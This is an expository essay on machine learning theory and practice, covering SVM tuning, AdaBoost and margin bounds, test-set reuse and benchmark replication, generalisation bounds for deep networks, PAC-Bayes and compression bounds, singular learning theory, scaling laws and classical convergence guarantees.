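Users of support vector machines chose their settings by cross-validation. Hsu, Chang and Lin (2003) wrote the standard instructions for LIBSVM, a popular software package, in *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*. They recommend rescaling the features, using a Gaussian kernel, and trying 110 combinations of *C* and the kernel's width by cross-validation. They tell readers that "users do not need to understand the underlying theory". On a dataset about vehicles, accuracy was 2 per cent with the default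 settings, 12 per cent after rescaling, and 88 per cent after the search. On a dataset from astroparticle physics, rescaling alone raised accuracy from 67 to 96 per cent, and the search added less than a percentage point.

Practitioners thus took the form of the method from theory and chose its settings using held-out data. It is less certain that the method worked because of the margin. Burges wrote in 1998 that no theory yet guaranteed good generalisation for support vector machines. One difficulty is that structural risk minimisation requires the nested classes to be fixed in advance, whereas the margin depends on the data. John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues resolved this difficulty the same year with bounds that allow for that dependence. But in the early 2000s Ryan Rifkin and colleagues used kernel ridge regression as a classifier and found it about as accurate as support vector machines.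 Ridge regression also keeps the weights small but does not maximise a margin, so the kernel and the penalty on weights may explain much of the success of support vector machines.

### From weak learners to AdaBoost

Boosting has a better claim to be an invention of learning theory, because it began as a theoretical question. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant considered a "weak" learner, which for any distribution of examples finds a rule only slightly better than guessing, say with an error of 40 per cent. They asked whether a problem that has a weak learner must also have a strong one, whose error can be made as low as one likes.

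Robert Schapire proved in 1989 that a learning algorithm that reliably does slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that is as accurate as desired. His proof gave a procedure for doing so. It trains a first rule on ordinary examples, a second on a mixture that the first gets right exactly half the time, and a third on examples where the first two disagree, then takes a majority vote. If each rule has an error of at most *p* on its own distribution, the vote has an error of at most 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An error of 40 per cent therefore falls to at most 35.2 per cent. Treating the vote as a new rule and repeating the procedure lowers the bound to 28.4 per cent, and further repetitions lower it more.

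Yoav Freund and Schapire later found a more practical algorithm, AdaBoost, which works in rounds. Every one of *n* training examples starts with weight 1/*n*. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree, on the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong, which gives its weighted error *e*.
3. Give the classifier a vote of *α* = ½ ln((1 − *e*)/*e*), so that more accurate classifiers count for more.
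4. Multiply the weight of each wrongly classified example by e^*α* and of each correctly classified one by e^(−*α*), then divide all weights by their sum, *Z*.

Suppose the first classifier gets four of ten equally weighted examples wrong. Their weights rise from 0.1 to 0.125, and the other six fall to 0.083. The four mistakes now carry half the total weight, so the same classifier would do no better than chance and the next round needs a different one. The final classifier takes a weighted vote of the classifiers from all rounds.

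Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, recall the guarantee that the training error is at most the product of the normalising factors *Z* from each round. Multiplying the weight updates across rounds shows that this product equals the average over examples of e^(−*s*), where *s* is the total vote for the correct label minus the total vote against it. A misclassified example has *s* ≤ 0 and adds at least 1 to the sum, so the average is at least the share of mistakes. Each *Z* equals 2√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the weighted error in that round. If every round has an error of 40 per cent, *Z* is about 0.98, and after 339 rounds the product is below 1/1,000. On 1,000 examples, the training error must then be zero.

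This guarantee needs only a weighted error below one half in each round, which an engineer can check as the program runs. It does not need i.i.d. data. The theorem changed what engineers built. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost for a face detector fast enough for live video. Around the same time, Jerome Friedman and colleagues reinterpreted the algorithm as minimising a smooth loss one tree at a time, and extended it to other losses. Their version, gradient boosting, is the basis of XGBoost and LightGBM, software packages that remain standard choices for tabular data.

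### Why boosting resists overfitting

Users wanted low error on new data as well as on the training set. Freund and Schapire's early bound on the generalisation gap grew as √(*Td*/*n*), where *T* is the number of rounds, *d* the VC dimension of the simple classifiers and *n* the number of training examples. It predicted that AdaBoost would soon overfit, but in experiments in the mid-1990s, test error often kept falling long after training error had reached zero.

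In 1998 Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee proposed an explanation based on margins. An example's margin is the weighted share of votes for the correct label minus the share against it, so it runs from −1 to 1. They proved that for any threshold *θ*, the true error is at most the share of training examples with margins of *θ* or less, plus a term proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to √(*d*/(*nθ*²)). This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. Further rounds can widen the margins even when no training mistakes remain, which lowers the bound.

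Leo Breiman tested the margin explanation of AdaBoost in 1999 by designing an algorithm, arc-gv, that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. It produced consistently larger margins than AdaBoost but had higher test errors on almost every dataset. Breiman concluded that the explanation was in serious doubt.

Reyzin and Schapire repeated Breiman's experiment with 500 rounds of decision trees, each with 16 leaves, and confirmed the result. On breast cancer data, for instance, arc-gv had a test error of 3.0 per cent and AdaBoost 2.5. But the bound also depends on *d*, the richness of the trees, and Breiman had fixed their number of leaves but not their shape. Arc-gv's trees were deeper, with an average depth of 9.7 on the cancer data against 7.9 for AdaBoost's, and individually they had larger gaps between training and test error. When Reyzin and Schapire used stumps, which are trees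 with a single split, arc-gv could not make its classifiers more complex. It raised the smallest margin on three of the five datasets, but its average margin was far below AdaBoost's on all five, and AdaBoost had the lower test error on four.

The reply shows that Breiman's experiment does not refute the bound, but depth cannot be the whole explanation. When the task was to tell the digit 1 from 7, the two algorithms' trees had almost equal average depths, 7.47 and 7.41, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly double AdaBoost's, at 1.76 per cent compared with 0.96 per cent. Reyzin and Schapire say that a decisive experiment would need a kind of simple classifier with fixed complexity on which arc-gv achieves larger margins overall, and that they could not find one. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues later proved a sharper bound using a different measure of the margins, which suggests that the smallest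 margin may not be crucial.

The bound is also far larger than the measured error. On the digits 4 and 9, AdaBoost's smallest margin was 0.49 with 1,000 training examples. It used trees with 16 leaves, which have a VC dimension of at least 16. Even with the hidden factors set to 1, the bound is therefore at least about 26 per cent, while the measured error was 2 per cent. At best, the margin theory explains whether test error rises or falls.

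### The arithmetic of a test set

A test set avoids these difficulties because it needs no hypothesis class. Suppose that a model has true error *p* and makes mistakes on a share *q* of *n* fresh examples. For any positive *s*, the chance that *q* exceeds *p* by *t* or more is at most the average of e^(*sn*(*q* − *p*)) divided by e^(*snt*). Because the examples are independent, that average is a product of *n* factors, and Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that each is at most e^(*s*²/8). Choosing *s* = 4*t* makes the limit smallest, at e^(−2*nt*²). Counting errors in both directions doubles it. Setting 2e^(−2*nt*²) to 0.05 gives

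*t* = √(ln 40/(2*n*)).

With 10,000 held-out examples, *t* is 1.4 percentage points, and the interval has the same width whether the model has ten weights or a trillion.

A test-set bound requires that nobody used the test examples to choose the model. An engineer can still compare many models if they are all fixed in advance. For 1,000 models, the margin of error grows only to 2.3 points. But the bound no longer applies when each score influences the next model. For example, a competitor could try to predict a test set of 10,000 coin flips by submitting 1,000 lists of random guesses and reversing every list that scores below 50 per cent. The lists would then average about 50.4 per cent. A majority vote of all 1,000 would score about 60 per cent on the test set, but still 50 per cent on new flips.

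Theorists responded with schemes to keep reused test sets reliable. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) recommends accessing the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, which adds enough noise to its answers that no single test example affects them much. Most researchers used neither scheme and kept downloading the same public test sets.

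### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models on the test sets of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much damage this had done. They built new test sets by following the original procedures, with the same image sources, similar upload dates and the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. They then ran published models on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

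Every model did worse on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, far more than sampling error could explain. The newest models lost the least, the opposite of what we would expect if tuning on the old images were the cause, since they came after the most tuning. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

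Recht and colleagues suspected instead that the new images were slightly harder. They assembled three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all correctly labelled, which differed in how often human checkers had picked an image as an example of its category:

| Average share of checkers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test set, points |
|---|---|
| 73 per cent | −11.8 |
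| 85 per cent | −3.2 |
| 93 per cent | +2.1 |

The original images had a share of 71 per cent, so the first version seemed the closest match. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that the matching was flawed. Each new image had only about ten checkers, so some images reached the required share by luck and were harder than their share indicated. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

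The experiment cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new data by the same amount, but other evidence makes serious damage unlikely. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on one test set and the organisers rank them on another, used only once. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) reports a similar result for SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage.

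Theorems about reusing a test set describe the worst case, and the competitor who submits coin flips is trying to cheat. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reuse by ordinary researchers does less harm. Researchers tend to build only on clear improvements, much as the Ladder requires, and they try similar models, which make many of the same mistakes. The experiments do not favour either reason.

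### Did benchmarks matter more than theory?

Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the theory of test-set reuse, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that "benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning." A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed test set on which researchers compete. By his account, this competition has been the main way that machine learning advances, even though whatever theory supported benchmarks failed as soon as people used them. Under the rules of statistics, researchers should have kept test sets locked away, but they put them on the internet.

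*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise describes benchmarks as a tool for funding decisions that became the field's dominant method, in which a new algorithm must beat the best previous score to count as progress.

Hardt argues that benchmarks reliably produce rankings of models, but that accuracies change from one dataset to another. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The Hoeffding interval concerns the accuracy of one model on one distribution, so it does not explain why rankings should carry over to another distribution.

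His argument is persuasive for image recognition after 2012, where no generalisation bound led to the winning designs. It fits the 1990s less well, because support vector machines and AdaBoost came out of learning theory. Still, users adopted these methods, too, for their scores on shared datasets, and set their parameters by cross-validation.

Hardt also doubts that the luck will last. Language models train on crawls of the web, so a model may rank higher only because it saw more material like the test. He recommends fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from several tasks into one ranking, and on some of these benchmarks, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

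## Generalisation bounds and deep networks

A test set measures how well a network predicts, but it does not explain why a network with more weights than training examples predicts well. The bounds behind support vector machines don't explain it either. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images, the finite-class bound allows a generalisation gap of √(22,000,000/100,000), or about 15, although the largest possible gap is 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion images.

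A bound might be vacuous only because theorists had calculated it for too large a class of functions. If training reaches only a small, simple part of that class, a bound for that part could still be informative. An experiment in 2016 made this explanation much harder to believe.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on true labels and then on labels drawn at random, with the same training settings. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With random labels there is nothing to learn, yet the networks memorised them almost perfectly. The accuracies, in per cent, are for training without any explicit regularisation:

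| Network | Weights, millions | True labels, test images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1.7 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.2 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories, even though its settings had not been tuned for the task. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than ordinary training.

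A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class is the same whether a network is trained on true or random labels. With random labels, the Inception network's generalisation gap was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must allow at least that much. However the class is measured, the bound must then allow at least 90 points for the true labels too, where the actual gap was 14. Uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the predictions, also ignores the labels, so Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to it.

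Regularisation, the usual remedy for a rich class of functions, was not the main explanation for generalisation. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and training on randomly cropped images together raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent. This gain is useful but small compared with the 33-point gap between Inception and an MLP of similar size.

These results are consistent with the theorems. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a simple class is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a rich class may still do well on particular distributions. They also show why noisy data are awkward for the classical approach. If 5 per cent of labels are unpredictable, a network that fits every training label has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 5 per cent, so the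 gap between them never falls below 5 percentage points, however much data the network is trained on.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists next tried bounds that depend on the trained weights, which can differ between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random ones. Two prominent examples, by Peter Bartlett and colleagues and by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, multiply the layers' spectral norms, then divide by the network's margin on the training data and by √*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input.

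Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds change as the number of training examples, *n*, grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until 99 per cent of the training images were classified correctly by a wide margin. Test error fell roughly as *n*^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as *n*^0.68, because the weight norms grew faster than √*n*. Ten times as many examples therefore cut the error by more than 60 per cent but multiplied the bounds by almost five. In these experiments, they updated the weights after every example. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

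Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence itself and built an example where it must fail. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the signal and many more, *D* of them, that are pure noise. Labels are +1 or −1. A linear classifier's weights start at zero, and gradient descent adds to them each training input multiplied by its label. The weights therefore contain both the signal and the noise from every training example.

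On any input, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct answer. On a new input, the noise is unrelated to the stored noise and contributes almost nothing when *D* is far larger than *n*, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training input, the stored copy of that input's own noise contributes about 32 more. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes this contribution to about −32 and the total to about −28, so the classifier gets all the altered examples wrong.

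Reversing the noise in a dataset produces another dataset that is exactly as probable, since the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires every learned function's error on every dataset to be close to its true error, apart from a small share *δ* of datasets that may be excluded. For at least 1 − 2*δ* of the datasets, neither the dataset nor its reversed version is excluded. The bound must therefore cover a classifier whose true error is near 0 but whose error on the reversed version of its training set is 1, so the bound on the gap between these errors cannot be much below 1. This is true even if the class contains only functions that gradient descent finds, all of them accurate.

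Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary was accurate overall but bulged around each training point. They conjecture that deep networks in general are simple on a large scale and intricate on a small one. Their proof covers only their constructed examples, and it does not settle whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

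### Which measures track the gap?

A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this with 40 measures and more than 10,000 convolutional networks. In the main experiment they took three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network with each of the 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss. They then scored how well the ranking by each measure matched the ranking by generalisation gap, from 1 if the two rankings agreed on every pair of networks to −1 if they disagreed on every pair.

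| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 |
| Bound based on VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 |
| Path norm (based on products of weights along paths through the network) | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.48 |
| The gap itself with a little random noise added | 0.71 |

The spectral bound ordered only about 23 per cent of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Networks with more weights tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Sharpness, which measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, ordered about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether each measure still predicted the gap once the settings were known, and found that the spectral bound had mostly reflected depth. In a 2020 follow-up, Gintare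 Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues found that every measure they tried failed under some change of settings.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

Sharpness matters in theory because of PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. These bounds concern a distribution over weights rather than a single setting. The theorist fixes a distribution *P* before seeing the data and chooses another, *Q*, after training. The network draws its weights afresh from *Q* for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its average true error exceeds its average training error by at most

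√((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*n*/*δ*))/(2(*n* − 1))).

KL(*Q*‖*P*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much *Q* differs from *P*. If many settings around the trained weights work about equally well, *Q* can spread over all of them and keep the divergence small. With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 allows a gap of about 22 percentage points. The term in the same position in the finite-class bound was 22 million.

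Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, started from trained networks and used gradient descent to find the probability distribution over weights, *Q*, with the lowest error bound. On a two-class version of the handwritten digits dataset, they proved true errors of at most 16 to 22 per cent for networks with far more weights than examples. Held-out data gave an upper bound of about 3 per cent. The guarantee applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from *Q*, whereas engineers use fixed weights.

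Compression bounds apply to networks with fixed weights. They favour functions with shorter descriptions, as Solomonoff induction does, so they depend on the length of the compressed network instead of the size of the class. With 50,000 examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points between training and true error requires a network that compresses to about 180 bytes. A sharper formula for networks that make no training errors raises this to just under a kilobyte. Even so, in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues proved that a specially compressed network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

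Generalisation bounds are harder to prove for language models, because the words of a text are not independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the independent examples and limited the loss by mixing each prediction with a small share of random guessing. They also restricted training so that a short list of numbers determined all the changes to the random starting weights. This gave bounds better than random guessing for models with over 800 million parameters, and larger models had better bounds. However, the method required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which some of the same researchers later said "cripples model performance".

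*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents as data points, which gives far more of them. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) had already taken this approach. In a typical case, with three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the 2025 bound is about 1.8 nats (units of log loss) per token above a training loss of about 2. A loss of 2 nats means the model gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7, on a geometric average. The bound guarantees about 1 in 45, while random guessing gives 1 in 50,000.

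The guarantee that Finzi and colleagues prove is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It keeps the training text up to each point fixed and bounds how well the model would predict other possible next tokens, so it does not cover new documents. The bound improved with size among the models they tested, but they left out the largest, a 12-billion-parameter model, because it did not compress properly. A smaller upper bound on the generalisation gap does not prove that the gap itself is smaller, and the improvement depends on trends that they measured rather than derived from theory.

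### Did the theory already exist?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that generalisation never needed rethinking, because PAC-Bayes and compression bounds use decades-old ideas. Wilson recommends giving a learner a very flexible class of functions and a mild preference for simple ones, with no hard limit on size. The paper illustrates this with a degree-150 polynomial and a penalty that rises with the power of *x*. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly, much as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did. PAC-Bayes bounds also pass the random-label test, since on handwritten digits they are informative for true labels and vacuous for random ones.

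Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that calling this preference "simplicity" hides an assumption. A compression bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the language chosen beforehand. Classical theory could link the simplicity of a class of functions to a small gap between training and test error without assuming anything about which functions are likely to be right.

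Wilson is right that the bounds are valid without this assumption. One can train a network, compress it and compute a valid upper limit on its error. But that limit is computed after training and applies only to that network. It does not explain why real images and texts allow accurate networks to be so compressible. To explain that, Wilson relies on Goldblum and colleagues' evidence for a shared simplicity bias.

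PAC-Bayes bounds measure how much a network has learned beyond its prior, relative to the amount of data. They are a poor way to choose a model, because a few thousand held-out examples give a much tighter limit on its error with almost no effort. In 2021 María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained experimental networks to minimise these bounds, but no well-known deep network was selected using one. There may also be less need to alter a network before computing a bound, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports informative bounds for networks as trained.

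Generalisation bounds have influenced training methods. In 2020 Pierre Foret and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes bound to motivate sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that have a low loss and are surrounded by other weights with a low loss. The method improved accuracy on many image tasks, and other researchers adopted it. In 2022 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion argued that the bound does not adequately explain why the method works.

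### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the number of weights with another measure of complexity, the learning coefficient *λ*. In classical Bayesian statistics, the complexity penalty for a model with *d* parameters is about (*d*/2) ln *n*. The derivation assumes that any small change to the best parameters changes the model's predictions, which is false for neural networks because many different weights give the same function. Watanabe proved that the penalty in such cases is about *λ* ln *n*, where *λ* can be far below *d*/2.

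The coefficient *λ* describes how fast the volume of weight settings with a loss below some threshold shrinks as the threshold falls. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², only *a* = *b* = 0 gives zero loss, and 0.008 per cent of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is (*ab*)², as when a network multiplies two weights and the right answer is zero, every setting with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 gives zero loss, and 5.6 per cent of settings have a loss below 0.0001. Both models have two weights, but *λ* is 1 for the first and ½ for the second.

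The case for the theory is that it derives the right complexity measure from the structure of the model and explains why counting weights fails. If the class contains the true function, a learner that averages over all weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability has an expected excess loss of about *λ*/*n*. The theory has one practical success in Watanabe's information criterion, WAIC, which statisticians use to compare Bayesian models. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues developed a way to estimate a local version of *λ* around a trained network's weights. Researchers have since tracked this estimate while training small language models, and its changes coincide with stages in which the models acquire new internal structure.

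Engineers train with gradient descent and do not average over weights, and nobody has shown in general that the two methods favour the same solutions. The theorems describe what happens as data grow without limit while the network stays the same size. Exact values of *λ* are known for only a few kinds of network, such as those with purely linear layers, so estimates for other networks are hard to check. The theory also assumes that a task has good solutions with a low *λ*. So far researchers have used it to study training, but it has not visibly changed how anyone builds large networks.

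### Did theory make models too small?

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that the classical advice against large classes extended to networks with many parameters trained without regularisation. Wilson quotes a standard statistics textbook which warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Some engineers acted on such advice. Around 1990, Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed removing unimportant weights from trained networks, partly because they expected smaller networks to generalise better.

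Not everyone followed the advice to keep models small. By the mid-1990s, Bayesian statisticians were fitting models with more parameters than data points, and in 1996 Steve Lawrence and colleagues reported that oversized networks could have lower test error. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million images. Its designers wrote that memory and training time mainly limited its size. They were also concerned about overfitting, but addressed it with regularisation rather than a smaller network. Fear of overfitting probably kept some earlier models small, but slow computers would have done so anyway, and nobody has separated the two effects.

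In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern that earlier advice on model size had missed, which they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as the bias–variance trade-off suggests. The error peaks where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

Linear regression shows how the peak arises. Suppose that there are 100 training examples, that the features are independent with equal variance, and that the noise in the targets has variance 1. When several sets of weights fit perfectly, the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. The noise then adds the following amounts to the expected squared error:

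| Number of features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error due to noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With about 100 features, only one set of weights fits the data, and those weights may have to be very large to reproduce the noise. Many sets fit when there are 1,000 features, and the set with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across all the features. Total error falls again only if the learner also keeps enough of the signal, which it may not.

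Physicists had described the double descent peak in test error by 1989, as Wilson notes. In 2023, Alicia Curth and colleagues showed that for several simpler methods, the second descent disappears when error is plotted against the effective number of parameters instead of the actual number. They did not examine deep networks. Double descent therefore corrects a naive reading of the bias-variance trade-off, but it came too late to start the move to large networks. It also helps little in choosing the size of today's language models, which are usually trained on many more tokens than they have parameters and do not fit their training text exactly.

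### Scaling laws

The designers of large language models now set their size with scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the loss of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens to

*E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

The formula for loss takes its form from a classical decomposition of error like the one Bottou and Bousquet used. *E* is the unavoidable loss, the second term is the loss added by a limited model, and the third is the loss added by limited data and unfinished training. Theory thus suggested the formula's shape, while its five constants came from experiments.

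Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The best split is where *αA*/*N*^*α* equals *βB*/*D*^*β*. The exponents *α* and *β* turned out to be similar, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. For a budget of 5.8 × 10²³ operations, the best split is about 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues built a model of that size, Chinchilla, which outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had used about as much compute in training, but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens.

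An earlier scaling law had favoured larger models over more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that, with ten times the computing power, engineers should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the discrepancy to the earlier runs' learning-rate schedules, which did not match the length of training. Relying on the earlier measurements therefore led designers to build models too large for their data, a mistake that better measurements corrected within two years.

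Neither law has been proved to hold beyond the models tested, and both count only the compute used in training. A smaller model needs less compute each time it is used, so developers now often train on many more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

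## Convergence guarantees for gradient-based training

A scaling law predicts the loss of a fully trained model, so it assumes that training works. Convergence theorems give conditions under which an algorithm is guaranteed to reach a low loss, or at least to settle. The strongest theorems require a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Even so, a bound for convex losses has recently helped to set the learning rates of language models.

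### Three classical guarantees

The oldest guarantee is for the perceptron. Training starts with all weights at zero. After each mistake, the algorithm adds the input to the weights if the right answer was yes, and subtracts it if the right answer was no. If no input is longer than *R* and some weight vector of length 1 separates the two classes with a margin of at least *M*, the perceptron makes at most *R*²/*M*² mistakes, whatever the order of the examples.

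The proof bounds the weights after *k* mistakes. Each mistake raises the dot product of the weights with *u* by at least *M*, so the dot product is at least *kM*. Each mistake also raises the squared length of the weights by at most *R*², because weights that give the wrong answer have a dot product of zero or less with the correction. Their length is therefore at most *R*√*k*. Since *u* has length 1, the dot product cannot exceed the length of the weights, so *kM* ≤ *R*√*k*, which gives *k* ≤ *R*²/*M*². With *R* = 1 and *M* = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. If no weights separate the classes, as with XOR, the theorem does not apply and the weights never stop changing.

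In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied algorithms that receive noisy measurements, as stochastic gradient descent does. Their conditions on the step sizes *η*₁, *η*₂, … are

*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … = ∞ and *η*₁² + *η*₂² + … < ∞.

Stochastic gradient descent converges to the minimum of a suitable convex loss if its step sizes meet two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, so that the steps can cover any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the accumulated noise stays finite. A step size of 1/*t* at step *t* satisfies both conditions, while a constant step size breaks the second. But any finite list of step sizes can be the start of an infinite sequence that satisfies both, so the conditions don't help an engineer choose step sizes for a run that will stop after 100,000 steps.

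The descent lemma limits the size of a single step of ordinary gradient descent. If the curvature of the loss *L* (the rate at which its slope changes) never exceeds *S* in any direction, a step of size *η* lowers the loss by at least *η*(1 − *ηS*/2)|∇*L*|², which is positive if *η* is below 2/*S*.

A quadratic shows what happens above that limit. The function 5*x*² has curvature 10 and slope 10*x*, so each step replaces *x* with (1 − 10*η*)*x*. The limit is 2/10 = 0.2:

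| Step size | Multiplier for each step | Distance from the minimum after 20 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 3,325 |

With a learning rate above 0.2, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With several weights, the steepest direction limits the learning rate for all of them, so progress along flat directions is slow.

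For a non-convex loss, the descent lemma shows only that the gradient must become small at some point, which may be a poor solution.

### The fear of non-convex losses

Long before the "alchemy" dispute, Yann LeCun was claiming that the field had abandoned neural networks because they lacked a convergence guarantee. In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (2007), he told the NIPS community that it suffered from an "acute convexivitis epidemic". He said that many people had feared backpropagation since 1985 because it had no convergence guarantee, and that researchers now treated convexity as a virtue in any new model.

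LeCun's evidence was that a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel had an error rate of 43.3 per cent on cluttered pictures of toys, compared with 7.8 per cent for a convolutional network. On plain backgrounds, the figures were 11.6 and 5.8 per cent. Convexity had not helped on these tasks. But the same talk included results on handwritten digits for methods with no built-in knowledge of images, and there the support vector machine had an error rate of 1.40 per cent, compared with 1.60 per cent for a standard network with one hidden layer. A researcher without an architecture suited to the data therefore had a good practical reason to prefer the convex method.

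Other fields were less cautious about non-convex models. LeCun pointed out that speech and handwriting recognition had long relied on them because they worked better. Engineers in those fields used the models without a convergence guarantee, so the fear of non-convexity was strongest among machine learning researchers.

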